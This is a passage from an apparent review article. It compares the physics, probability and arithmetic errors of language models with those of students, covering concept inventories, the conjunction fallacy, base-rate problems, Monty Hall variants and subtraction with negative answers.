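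In 5 of its 12 errors, ChatGPT chose the students' most common wrong answer. That is slightly more than the 3 matches that random choice among the four wrong options would give on average, and random choice would give 5 or more about one time in six. Students who missed these questions chose the most common wrong answer about 61% of the time, which would give about 7 matches. On the question about a thrown ball, ChatGPT chose an option in which an upward force fades and gravity grows stronger as the ball falls. Only 11% of the students chose that option, while 50% chose the usual version of the error, which also includes a fading upward force. By the February tests for *AI and the FCI*, ChatGPT was answering this question correctly.

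Wheeler and Scherr (2023) concluded in *ChatGPT reflects student misconceptions in physics* that ChatGPT's answers were consistent with an accurate grasp of theory, but that it often made errors when applying the theory to a particular system, with many of the same misconceptions as students. In their extended study with Lovitt, ChatGPT averaged 51% on the inventory, scoring 88% on Newton's third law, 23% on questions about describing motion and 19% on Newton's second law, which relates force to acceleration.

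ChatGPT did best on Newton's third law, which is odd for a model that imitates human writing, because students have lasting trouble with that law. A likely reason is that the third law has a familiar verbal formula, while no such formula gives the path of a puck after a kick. Anyone who can recite that every action has an equal and opposite reaction can answer the question about the truck, and ChatGPT more or less did that.

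Some of ChatGPT's errors were not ones that students make. Both Wheeler and colleagues and *AI and the FCI* describe answers in which the rocket that fires its engine sideways travels in a circle. This is wrong because the rocket's thrust keeps pointing the same way, and a force makes an object circle only if it keeps turning with the motion. *AI and the FCI* doubts that many first-year students picture a circling rocket. It suggests instead that physics texts often discuss forces at right angles to the motion in connection with circular motion, so a model trained on them may associate the two. Wheeler and colleagues similarly suggest that ChatGPT mistook the question for a common type of orbit problem. If so, ChatGPT learned from correct physics writing but applied it to the wrong case.

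### GPT-4 and GPT-4o

Most of these errors disappeared within weeks. *AI and the FCI* tested two versions of ChatGPT on 23 of the inventory's questions, rewritten as text. The version based on GPT-3.5 got 15 right in February 2023, and the version based on GPT-4 got 22 right in March. GPT-4 missed only a question about a box pushed against friction, and its answer would have been correct if air resistance mattered. It answered correctly when told that air resistance was negligible. An expert would have found no fault with 20 of its 23 explanations, and it still gave the correct answers when the prompt asked for a novice's answers.

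Four of the older version's eight badly confused explanations were for questions that depend on spatial directions. In one question, a ball on a string is moving north when the string breaks. The older version correctly described the ball as continuing along the tangent to the circle, but gave that direction as east. GPT-4 gave the correct direction, north.

GPT-4o, a later model, could take images, so researchers could test it on the pages that students see. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, using physics inventories on subjects from mechanics to quantum physics and astronomy. Tufino and colleagues count 54 inventories in 35 languages. In every subject except laboratory skills, GPT-4o did better than the average student who had finished the relevant course. It did best in English and other European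 languages. The laws of motion are the same in every language, so at least some of its errors must have come from difficulty with the text or the page rather than from false beliefs about physics.

### An inventory that no model had seen

Researchers and teachers have used these inventories for years or decades, and some questions and answers have reached the web despite efforts to keep them private. Tufino and colleagues wanted a test that no model could have memorised, so they used the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, which has 21 questions about how motion looks to different observers, including those who are accelerating or in free fall. Ordinary textbooks cover the physics, but the questions had never been online when the researchers ran the test, between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026.

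Three models each answered every question 30 times, working from a screenshot of one question at a time, for a total of 1,890 answers. The comparison group was 267 first-year physics students at the University of Trento.

| | Mean accuracy | Questions right every time | Questions right less than half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
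| Students | 62% | 0 | 7 |

The ranking of the models isn't fair to GPT-5.2, because both Gemini models ran with reasoning on. The comparison with students is more informative. On three of the 21 questions, these students' most popular answer was wrong, so always choosing their most popular answer would score 18 out of 21, or 86%. Both Gemini models got those three questions right in every run. GPT-5.2 missed one of them in 93% of runs, but it never chose the students' most popular answer.

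When a model missed a question, its most common wrong answer usually differed from the students' most common wrong answer. The two matched on 1 of the 4 questions that Gemini 3 Flash ever missed, 2 of 5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4 of 11 for GPT-5.2, or 7 of 20 in total. Choosing at random among three wrong options would produce about the same share of matches, though slightly fewer on the questions that have four wrong options.

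Counting individual answers makes the resemblance look even weaker. The published percentages imply that between 26 and 60 of the models' 259 wrong answers (10–23%) matched the students' most common error on that question. These matches were mostly on questions that a model rarely missed. On the questions a model missed most, its most frequent answer was usually one that few students gave.

Tufino and colleagues also found that the models' answers were more concentrated than the students'. They measured the spread of answers to each question by its entropy,

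*H* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of answers that went to option *i*. If every answer is the same, the entropy is zero. For the invented class's answers about the thrown ball, at 30, 45, 15 and 10%, it is 1.78 bits. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between model and students across the 21 questions and checks whether they mostly point the same way, gave a clear result for all three models (p < 0.005).

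However, a model that is always right also has an entropy of zero, and Gemini 3 Flash was always right on 17 of the 21 questions. The test would therefore find a difference even if the models' few errors were as scattered as the students'. Individual questions give better evidence. On one about liquid in a container on a smooth slope, GPT-5.2 chose the same wrong option all 28 times it erred. 79% of students also missed the question, but fewer than half of them chose the students' most common wrong answer. The model's consistency is partly to be expected, because all its answers come from one model.

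### A drone over a river

To find out where the errors came from, Tufino and colleagues had each model describe the picture, reason through the physics step by step, and then choose an answer by letter. They judged each of the 1,890 responses on three points: whether the description of the picture was correct, whether the physics was correct (even if the model had misread the picture), and whether the chosen letter followed from the reasoning.

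In one question, a person on a bridge watches a boat pass at constant speed. At that moment, a drone takes off and flies straight across the river, also at constant speed. Does the drone move faster, slower or at the same speed when seen from the boat rather than the bridge, or is it impossible to say without knowing the speeds?

A drone flying straight across a river moves faster as seen from a boat travelling along the river than as seen by a stationary observer. From the boat, the drone moves across the river at its own speed *d* and drifts backwards at the boat's speed *b*, so its total speed is √(*d*² + *b*²), which is always more than *d*. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, someone on the boat sees the drone move at 5. Most students (84%) answered correctly, and the most common error was to say that the speed is the same for both observers.

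GPT-5.2 said in all 30 runs that it is impossible to tell. This looks like a misconception about relative motion, but its descriptions had the drone flying partly along the river, in the boat's direction. If the drone's path makes an angle θ with the boat's, its speed as seen from the boat is

√(*d*² + *b*² − 2*db* cos θ)

and this is greater than *d* only when *b* is greater than 2*d* cos θ. In that situation one does need to know the speeds. GPT-5.2 had solved a different problem correctly, and the researchers coded all 30 errors as purely visual.

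Gemini 3 Pro misread the same picture and answered correctly in only 40% of runs. In another 20% it said the drone would look slower, and in most of those runs it also assumed that boats are generally slower than drones, though nothing in the question supported this. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 93% of runs.

Every error Gemini 3 Flash made came from misreading a picture. In 64 of Gemini 3 Pro's 72 wrong answers, the description of the picture was wrong but the physics was sound. The other 8 had errors in both.

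GPT-5.2 made genuine physics errors, but these were not always common human misconceptions. One question was about a pendulum on a rigid rod in free fall, where the weight at the end should move in a circle at constant speed. In 40% of runs, GPT-5.2 denied that the circular motion could continue, concluded that the weight would move in a straight line, and then chose a parabola as the closest option. Only 31% of students answered correctly, but their most common error was different. On a question about orbital motion, GPT-5.2 answered wrongly 17 times. Each time, it again read the picture correctly but got the physics wrong, and it chose an option that students rarely chose.

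The coding also revealed correct answers with bad explanations, which accuracy alone would have hidden. In its one correct answer about a liquid on a rough slope, GPT-5.2 wrote that the surface would tilt more steeply than the slope itself, which is impossible, and then chose the right option because it misread the picture. On the smooth slope, Gemini 3 Pro described the picture wrongly in 25 of 30 runs but still got every answer right, because its mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

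The codes describe what the models wrote, which may not reflect how they reached their answers. Assigning the codes also takes judgement, as Tufino and colleagues acknowledge. The coding of the drone question is fairly safe, since GPT-5.2's answer follows from the scene it described.

### What reasoning repaired

Tufino and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 again with its reasoning mode on, at medium and high settings. Its mean accuracy rose from 73% to about 85% at both settings. The table shows five questions it had often missed with reasoning off, and the main source of its errors on each.

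| Question | Main source of errors | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | Physics | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Orbital motion | Physics | 43% | 97% | 93% |
| Liquid on a smooth slope | Picture | 7% | 60% | 90% |
| Liquid on a rough slope | Picture | 3% | 23% | 13% |
| Drone over a river | Picture | 0% | 7% | 13% |

Reasoning almost eliminated the physics errors, even at the medium setting. It helped little with the drone problem, because the models were reasoning about a scene they had misread. Reasoning did remove most of the errors on the smooth slope, though these were also mainly visual. Working through the physics may sometimes show a model that its description of the scene makes no sense, or extra reasoning may lead it to look at the picture again, but the study doesn't establish what happened.

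A test of a newer model was also inconclusive. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026, so the researchers used its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a check at a different temperature. Accuracy rose from 13% to 100% on one question with a difficult diagram but fell from 40% to 17% on the drone question.

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic about diagrams. The researchers had models from late 2025 solve university problems three times each and marked the solutions by hand. Four recent models scored between 96 and 100% on mechanics problems in text. On five mechanics problems that needed a diagram, GPT-4o scored 81%, ChatGPT-5.1 96% and Gemini 3 Pro 100%. The researchers conclude that visual complexity is no longer a fundamental barrier. Five problems are too few to show that, given that Gemini 3 Pro misread the drone's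 path in most of its runs. The two results are compatible if a model reads most diagrams well and a few very badly.

### Why the errors changed after 2023

Models might have improved because their training text included the test questions. *AI and the FCI* gives reasons to doubt this for the Force Concept Inventory in 2023. The test's solutions were mostly behind passwords or in scanned images, usually separate from the questions. The author also checked that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to train such models, had not indexed the few sites he knew might hold them. Those checks could easily have missed a copy elsewhere.

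The relativity inventory is stronger evidence because its questions were not online. Memorised answers therefore don't explain the high scores of late 2025. But Tufino and colleagues did not give this test to models from 2023, so their results can't show how much of GPT-4's earlier jump was due to leaked questions. The models tested could also have been helped by similar problems in textbooks, which students have too.

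The evidence favors the explanation that language models have become better at physics. In 2023, ChatGPT failed on plain descriptions of pucks and rockets. By late 2025, models solved new questions that most students missed, and their written derivations were usually sound. GPT-5.2 still made physics errors without reasoning, but reasoning removed most of them. Post-training may account for part of the improvement.

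The shift from physics errors to misread pictures is partly due to how researchers ran the tests. In early 2023 they described the diagrams in words, so ChatGPT had no pictures to misread. Later studies used images, which introduced misreading as a source of error just as physics errors were declining. Researchers could separate the two kinds of error by giving the same model the same unpublished questions both as pictures and in words.

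Models that misread a diagram can also make an older kind of mistake, which is to assume that the problem is the usual one. In one problem from Donaldson and colleagues, a horizontal force pushes on a block on a slope. When GPT-4o and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to see that the force was horizontal, they assumed that it ran parallel to the slope, as it does in the standard version. Like ChatGPT's circling rocket, this error seems to come from textbook problems rather than from what students believe about motion.

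## Errors in probability

Probability questions usually consist of a few sentences and numbers, which avoids a complication found in mechanics, where a wrong answer may come from a misread diagram. Researchers can also check a model's answers against each other even when nobody knows the true probability, because some combinations of answers break the rules of probability whatever the facts are.

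### Five errors people make

In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, whose history of activism made her sound like a feminist. They asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and a feminist. About 85% of undergraduates chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first. This error is the conjunction fallacy. It breaks the rule that

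*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(A)

Some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) notes that the conjunction fallacy persists in versions designed to prevent such misunderstandings.

Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. Only 9 of the 108 people with a positive result are ill, or 8.3%. As a formula,

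0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.083

Many people answer about 90%, the test's hit rate. In 1982 the physician David Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 doctors answered about 75% in a similar problem about breast cancer, where the correct answer was about 8%. People do better when the problem gives counts of people instead of percentages. In experiments by Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995), using counts raised the share who reasoned correctly from 16% to 46%.

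The gambler's fallacy is the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the fallacy in casinos and in the decisions of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

Researchers studying how students learn probability have identified two more errors. Marie-Paule Lecoutre described the equiprobability bias, the belief that random outcomes must be equally likely. With two dice, rolling a five and a six is twice as likely as rolling two sixes, because either die can show the five. Many people say they are equally likely because both are a matter of chance. Clifford Konold described the outcome approach, in which people treat a question about probability as a request to predict what will happen next. Someone who reasons this way takes a 70% chance of rain to mean that it will rain, and thinks a dry day proves the forecast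 wrong.

### Linda and her replacements

Binz and Schulz reported in 2023 that GPT-3, an early language model, committed the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem, as people do. In the same year, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski found that ChatGPT made far fewer intuitive errors on trick questions than earlier models had. In one such question, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5 pence.

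Psychologists have written about the Linda and bat-and-ball problems for decades, usually explaining the correct answer. A model could therefore answer them correctly from memory, so researchers have written new problems.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked five models for the probabilities of single events and of combinations of events. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never rated a combination as more probable than one of its parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. The 50 questions form only ten sets, so the last two figures are based on very few errors.

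Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, participants in a study estimated the chances that Joe Biden or Donald Trump would win various states and combinations of states. Imannezhad and colleagues later gave GPT-5 the same task, asking it to answer as 553 of those participants, with matching age, gender, education and region. GPT-5 broke the rules of probability in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people, according to a summary in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

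GPT-5's errors were also milder. If someone gives Biden a 40% chance in Ohio and a 60% chance in Michigan, giving him a 50% chance of winning both states is a single violation because it exceeds only the Ohio figure. Giving him a 70% chance is a double violation because it exceeds both figures. People made both single and double violations, but GPT-5 made only single ones. The comparison is not quite even because people answered before the election, while GPT-5 had learned from text written after it.

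*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva et al., 2026) reports tests of Jev, a model by the company TypeSafe that chooses between given options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev answered the original conjunction problem correctly all 500 times, but it answered an edited version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95%.

In both versions, the question is whether a person is more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. The edit therefore did not change the logic. Imperatrice and colleagues do not print the edited text, so it is unclear whether they changed the name, the occupation, the description or all three.

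The thousand answers were repeated responses to only two questions, so the researchers wrote 30 more scenarios that varied in subject, wording, quality of grammar and language. Jev gave the wrong answer 54% of the time. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine.

Imperatrice and colleagues say their results do not establish that Jev had memorised the answer to the Linda problem. Jev got eleven new scenarios right every time, which would be surprising if it had only memorised one answer. But it got nine others wrong every time, so it had not learned the rule either. Jev also correctly answered adapted versions of three trick questions in all 1,500 attempts, so changing a familiar problem does not always make it fail. It is safer to conclude that a model's success on the original Linda problem is weak evidence that it will follow the rule elsewhere.

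Not all of Jev's errors look human either. In two scenarios, its accuracy was either 0% or 100%, depending on which option came first. People choose the feminist bank teller because the description fits her, which doesn't depend on the order of the options.

Jhang's conjunction experiment used new characters and newer chatbots. Jhang asked for the probabilities of single statements and of combinations, either in separate conversations or all at once. One character, Tomasz, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% probability that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club.

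When asked about the statements in separate conversations instead of together, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning rated the combination 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher relative to its less likely part. Models that see the statements together can check one answer against the other. Even in separate conversations, Sonnet 5.5 and the high-reasoning version of Flash rated the combination lower than its less likely part on average. This shows that the models usually respected the rule that a combination can't be more likely than any of its parts, though the averages could hide violations on individual questions.

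In a 2024 experiment cited by Jhang, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr replaced the words that trigger the stereotype with meaningless codes, and the models committed the fallacy less often. Their errors apparently depended on associations between words, which is close to the usual explanation of the human error.

### Base rates with and without working

Jhang also gave six model configurations problems like the disease test, with the figures set out clearly, and varied the prevalence of the condition. With a hit rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, the correct answer is 8.3% when the prevalence is 1%, 50% when it is 10%, and 79.4% when it is 30%. Someone who ignored the prevalence would give the same answer all three times. All six configurations gave answers close to the correct ones, including Qwen3-8B, a small model, with its reasoning mode off.

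*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) found something similar with urn problems, where a model has to combine a starting probability with evidence from drawn chips. It reports that nine of ten model configurations did this correctly to within rounding.

The models did much worse when Jhang put the figures into short stories and asked for an estimate. The table shows how many percentage points off the answers were, averaged over eight stories and four ways of asking.

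| Model | Reasoning mode | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | On | 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Off | 6.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 19.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 120B | Off | 23.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 32.9 |

Qwen3-8B was almost exact in the first experiment and about 33 points off in this one. The stories may have made the figures harder to use, but the first experiment also let models write an explanation before the final answer. A later experiment with four models suggests that writing out the reasoning helps. Their average error was 5.1 points when they gave a single estimate and 0.8 when Jhang told them to work through the arithmetic. Asking for several candidate answers instead raised the average error to 7.8 points, and asking for a weight on each candidate raised it to 10.5.

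A person who answers 90% in the disease problem typically misunderstands what the test result means. A model that gets the problem right whenever it can write out the steps probably has trouble doing the calculation in one go, though it can give the same answer as that person. In the stories, Qwen3-8B's answer on the percentage scale matched one of the three figures in the text (the prevalence, the hit rate or the false-positive rate) 14 times out of 32. Some of those answers may have been the hit rate, as in human base-rate neglect, but repeating a number from the question is a simpler explanation for the matches than a belief about medical tests.

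CogBias combines base-rate neglect with other errors of judgement, such as being swayed by an irrelevant number, so it cannot settle whether models neglect base rates. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, all older models. Information meant to trigger a bias moved their estimates by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points. Telling the models to think carefully and use only objective facts lowered their accuracy on these questions by 4.4%.

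Huang and colleagues also looked for biases inside Llama and Qwen. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that separated prompts encouraging a bias from prompts warning against it. Subtracting that direction as the model answered reduced biased answers by 26 to 32% across four families of bias. However, random directions worked almost as well, so the result is weak evidence that the models store a human bias in a particular place.

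### When more evidence lowers the estimate

The models that did well on conjunctions in OptimismBench failed another test of consistency. Cho and Koshiyama call it dose-response, after the idea that a larger dose of a drug should have a larger effect. Each set of questions describes the same situation with four levels of evidence, from weakest to strongest. To take an invented example, a set could ask how likely a student is to pass an exam after doing zero, two, five or ten practice papers. The estimates don't have to be accurate, but they should not fall as the number of papers rises.

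| Model | Conjunction violations | Dose-response reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 29.2% |
| Mistral Large | 10% | 27.8% |

The 96 questions form 24 sets of four, with 72 pairs of neighbouring steps. A reversal is a pair in which the estimate moved in the wrong direction. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that post-training teaches models to follow a one-step rule, such as the conjunction rule, more easily than it teaches them to update consistently over several steps.

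The reversals may have more mundane explanations. The models answered each question separately, without access to their previous estimate, and random variation can easily reverse two estimates that are close together. The questions may also be partly responsible. If some steps don't clearly strengthen the evidence, every model would appear to fail on them. This could explain why five models from three companies all had reversal rates of around 30%, and why the three models tested in ten languages stayed between 26 and 47%.

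People might well make the same error. Imannezhad and colleagues describe two leading theories in which people's probability judgements are noisy, either because people make errors when reporting a probability or because they base it on a few remembered examples. Either kind of noise would sometimes make an estimate fall when it should rise. But OptimismBench has no human answers, so we don't know whether people asked these questions one at a time would reverse more or fewer than a third of the pairs.

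### The wrong sheep

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant chooses one of three doors. One hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to show a goat and offers the contestant a chance to switch. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong that often. Most people new to the puzzle think switching makes no difference.

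Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, changed the puzzle so that switching is the wrong choice. Their doors hide a car and two sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, which is worth a fortune. The host doesn't know this sheep is special. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another door that hides a sheep, picking at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

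The first choice was equally likely to be the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep or the car. If it was the valuable sheep, the host had to show the ordinary one. If it was the ordinary sheep, the host could not have shown it. If it was the car, the host would have shown the ordinary sheep half the time. The chosen door is therefore twice as likely to hide the valuable sheep as the car, so the contestant should stay.

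Several models said to switch doors in an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, where that answer no longer applied. People usually make a different error on the original puzzle, which is to think that both remaining doors are equally good. The models seem to have learned to switch from people who had explained the original puzzle correctly.

The sheep puzzle was one of 20 counterintuitive problems that the researchers gave to eight recent models, with and without a chain of thought. On average, the models got 59% of these right, compared with 96% of 50 ordinary textbook exercises. The best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84% of the counterintuitive ones right. The models solved nearly all the well-known paradoxes, with one exception, but their performance fell by more than 20% on disguised versions.

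The fall suggests that familiarity helped, but it doesn't measure memorisation exactly. Some of the fall may have occurred because disguised problems can be harder to understand. But some of the stronger models recognised the original problem despite the disguise, so the true effect of familiarity could be larger.

Avena and colleagues also tested whether wrong suggestions would mislead the models by adding a user's opinion to each counterintuitive problem. A wrong number of the kind that human intuition produces lowered accuracy by 11% in relative terms. Adding an argument with typical human fallacies lowered it by 7%, and a wrong answer and explanation from another model lowered it by 34%. These explanations came from the best-performing model that had missed the problem, so they were probably better written. Still, if models had mainly inherited human intuitions about chance, one would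 expect the human fallacies to be more persuasive.

### Coins, dice and random choices

People have a definite idea of what randomness looks like. *auto-psych* (2026) used AI agents to search for theories of how people judge sequences of coin flips. In several of the best theories, people compare a sequence with a mental prototype that has a typical share of heads and rate of switching between heads and tails. Other research has found that people expect more switching than chance produces, and the same expectation underlies the gambler's fallacy.

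Language models have a more basic problem with randomness. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), models played a game in which the best strategy is to choose unpredictably. Without a tool for generating random numbers, they made nearly the same choice every time. When they could see their earlier choices, some alternated, some kept to a quota and others still repeated the same choice. Unlike the repetition, the alternation resembles the human error of switching too often, but a model that has just read a list of its choices may simply be trying to balance them.

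Even when the researchers told the models what proportions to use, the models usually picked the more likely action. This resembles the outcome approach, in which a person who hears that there is a 70% chance of rain answers that it will rain. But the causes may differ, because the person has misunderstood what a probability means, while the model may interpret the instruction correctly and still assign nearly all its probability to one answer. When given a random number generator, every model came close to the requested proportions, which suggests that misinterpreting the instruction was not the main obstacle.

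The closest test of equiprobability found the opposite of Lecoutre's bias, in which students treat unequal chances as equal. *Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the probabilities that models gave to the next token after descriptions of equally likely outcomes. The models tended to favour the outcome mentioned first, even when the text stated that all were equally likely, though they could often give the correct probability when asked. Newer models still have such preferences. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), all but one of the models preferred "1" to "0", and in *Do Language Models Mix?* the order of the options affected the choice.

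Evidence on whether language models commit the gambler's fallacy comes mostly from the words they use. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) searched for words such as "streak" and "pattern" in what six models wrote while playing a simulated slot machine. The models sometimes described independent results as hot or cold. But nobody checked the keyword rules against human readings, and a model can mention a streak without expecting it to end.

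None of these experiments compares how often models and students give each answer to the same question, so they can't show whether models have the equiprobability bias, the outcome approach or the gambler's fallacy in the same proportions as students. A direct test would give both groups the two-dice question, along with variations that Lecoutre's students would answer differently from Konold's.

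### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared how well base models and their post-trained versions follow the rule that the probability that something happens and the probability that it doesn't must add up to 100%. They used 60 pairs of questions, asking separately, for example, how likely a student was to pass an exam and how likely the student was not to pass.

GPT-5.4's two answers added up to 110% on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6's to 92%. The errors disappeared when the question stated the probability. GPT-5.4 exaggerated the probability of both bad outcomes (55.5% on average) and good ones (54.2%), so Cho and Koshiyama's term for a total above 100%, "optimism", is misleading in its case.

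According to Imannezhad and colleagues, the probabilities people give to two alternatives usually add up to nearly 100%, as they should, when the question states both. Participants in the election study often broke this rule, but GPT-5 followed it almost perfectly. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) had earlier tested related rules on events in politics and the weather, and Jhang reports that the inconsistencies were smaller in larger models. Results from OptimismBench show that larger models are still inconsistent.

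Post-training raised the total in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points, and lowered it in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points. For example, Llama 3.1 70B went from 97% to 112%, while Qwen3-14B went from 116% to 100%. The starting points for the two larger Llama models are less certain, because the base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time. But the two versions of a model share the same imitation training, so the change must come from post-training. At least some of the inconsistency in current chatbots is therefore not copied from human writing.

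Models are more likely to have inherited the way people interpret words for probability. People attach rough numbers to words such as "unlikely" and "probable", and *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models' numbers follow much the same pattern. The pattern did not depend on a model's size or on post-training, which suggests that it comes from the training text. But models gave higher numbers than people did for hedging words. Asking for an explanation did not correct this, and for some models it seemed to make the difference larger.

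## Errors in arithmetic

When a pupil follows a wrong rule in arithmetic, researchers can work out the exact answer the pupil would give to any problem, then check whether a model gives the same one. They can also look inside a small model while it calculates, which may show why it went wrong.

### Faulty procedures

In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton showed that many pupils who get subtraction wrong are following a faulty procedure quite accurately. They called the faults in these procedures bugs. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes bugs as small, local misconceptions that cause systematic errors.

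One common bug is the smaller-from-larger rule. In every column, the pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, whichever is on top. For 52 − 38, this gives 8 − 2 = 6 in the units and 5 − 3 = 2 in the tens, so the pupil writes 26 instead of 14. The same pupil gets 58 − 32 right, because no column needs borrowing.

If *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the digits in column *i*, counting from zero at the units, the pupil calculates

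Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ| × 10ⁱ

The correct answer is the same sum without the absolute value bars. The two sums differ only in columns where the top digit is smaller, and each of these columns makes the pupil's answer too large by twice the shortfall. In 52 − 38, the units fall short by 6, so the answer is 12 too large. In 503 − 138, the shortfalls are 3 tens and 5 units, or 35 in total, so the pupil writes 435 instead of 365, which is 70 too large.

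In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn attribute a bug to a pupil only if it reproduces all of the pupil's answers on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Random errors would hardly ever meet this standard. By 1980 their group was finding few new bugs.

Brown and VanLehn explain bugs by supposing that a pupil who has missed or forgotten a step gets stuck when a problem requires it, then improvises a repair instead of giving up. For example, a pupil who cannot borrow gets stuck at 2 − 8. Swapping the digits leads to the answer 26, while writing 0 in that column leads to 20. A good theory of this kind should generate the bugs that pupils have, but none that experts consider too absurd to occur. Brown and VanLehn concede that their account of which steps go missing is inadequate, but they are more satisfied with their account of the repairs.

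A pupil can repair the same gap in several ways, so the theory predicted that pupils would switch between bugs. VanLehn later confirmed this. The cause of a pupil's errors can therefore stay the same even when the wrong answers change.

In *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* (1985), VanLehn argues that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from examples, rather than from what the teacher tells them. *Repair Theory* mentions a possible case, in which a pupil whose exercises all required borrowing concludes that one must always borrow. Language models also learn from examples, but probably from different ones, since pupils watch someone work through the columns, while much of the arithmetic in ordinary text gives only the result. In the algebra experiments described earlier, models seldom learned a faulty procedure from wrong final answers alone.

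### The missing minus sign

Base models do make errors in subtraction. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight of them, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, on problems of the form *a* − *b*. The answer was positive in half of the problems and negative in the other half.

The main test used only numbers that a model encodes as a single token. For Gemma-2 and Qwen3 these are 0 to 9, which allows 45 pairs with a negative answer. For Llama-3 and OLMo-2 they are 0 to 999, and the test used 2,000 random problems. It presented every problem in five formats, from a bare equation to a written instruction, and always took the model's most probable next token. The table shows the results for negative answers. "Size" counts an answer as right if the number is correct, with or without its minus sign.

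| Model | Fully right | Size right | Fully right after five examples | Size right after five examples | Instruction-tuned version, fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3% | 24.9% | 0% | 95.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7% | 33.8% | 0% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4% | 36.9% | 4.9% | 96.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4% | 72.4% | 55.1% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1% | 33.5% | 31.5% | 87.7% | 91.4% |
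| Llama-3-70B | 0.2% | 49.1% | 1.5% | 90.7% | 99.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7% | 95.6% | 19.0% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7% | 96.6% | 5.1% | 94.5% | 88.3% |

Nearly all the models did well when the answer was positive. OLMo-2-32B also scored above 99% on addition. The pattern was the same when the problem was written as −*b* + *a* and when the numbers were long enough to span several tokens. The difficulty is therefore in producing a negative answer, and depends little on where the minus sign appears in the question.

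Without solved examples, almost all of the OLMo models' errors were missing minus signs, but only some of the other models' errors were. Gemma-2-9B got the absolute value wrong three quarters of the time, on problems as simple as 3 − 8. With five solved examples, every model got the absolute value right at least 87% of the time, so the models could do the calculation. The examples improved the sign much less. Qwen3-14B, the only base model that was usually right without examples, was right only 15% of the time with ten. If most of the examples had positive answers, the models may have copied that pattern.

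The researchers always took the most probable token, so a model could score near zero even if it gave the minus sign a probability of, say, 40%.

The instruction-tuned versions scored between 88 and 100%. Jobanputra and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning supplied the missing practice, and they found subtractions with negative answers in the data used to tune OLMo-2. But some of the gain may come from the tuned models having more room to work through the problem, since they could write up to 500 tokens, compared with 20 for the base models.

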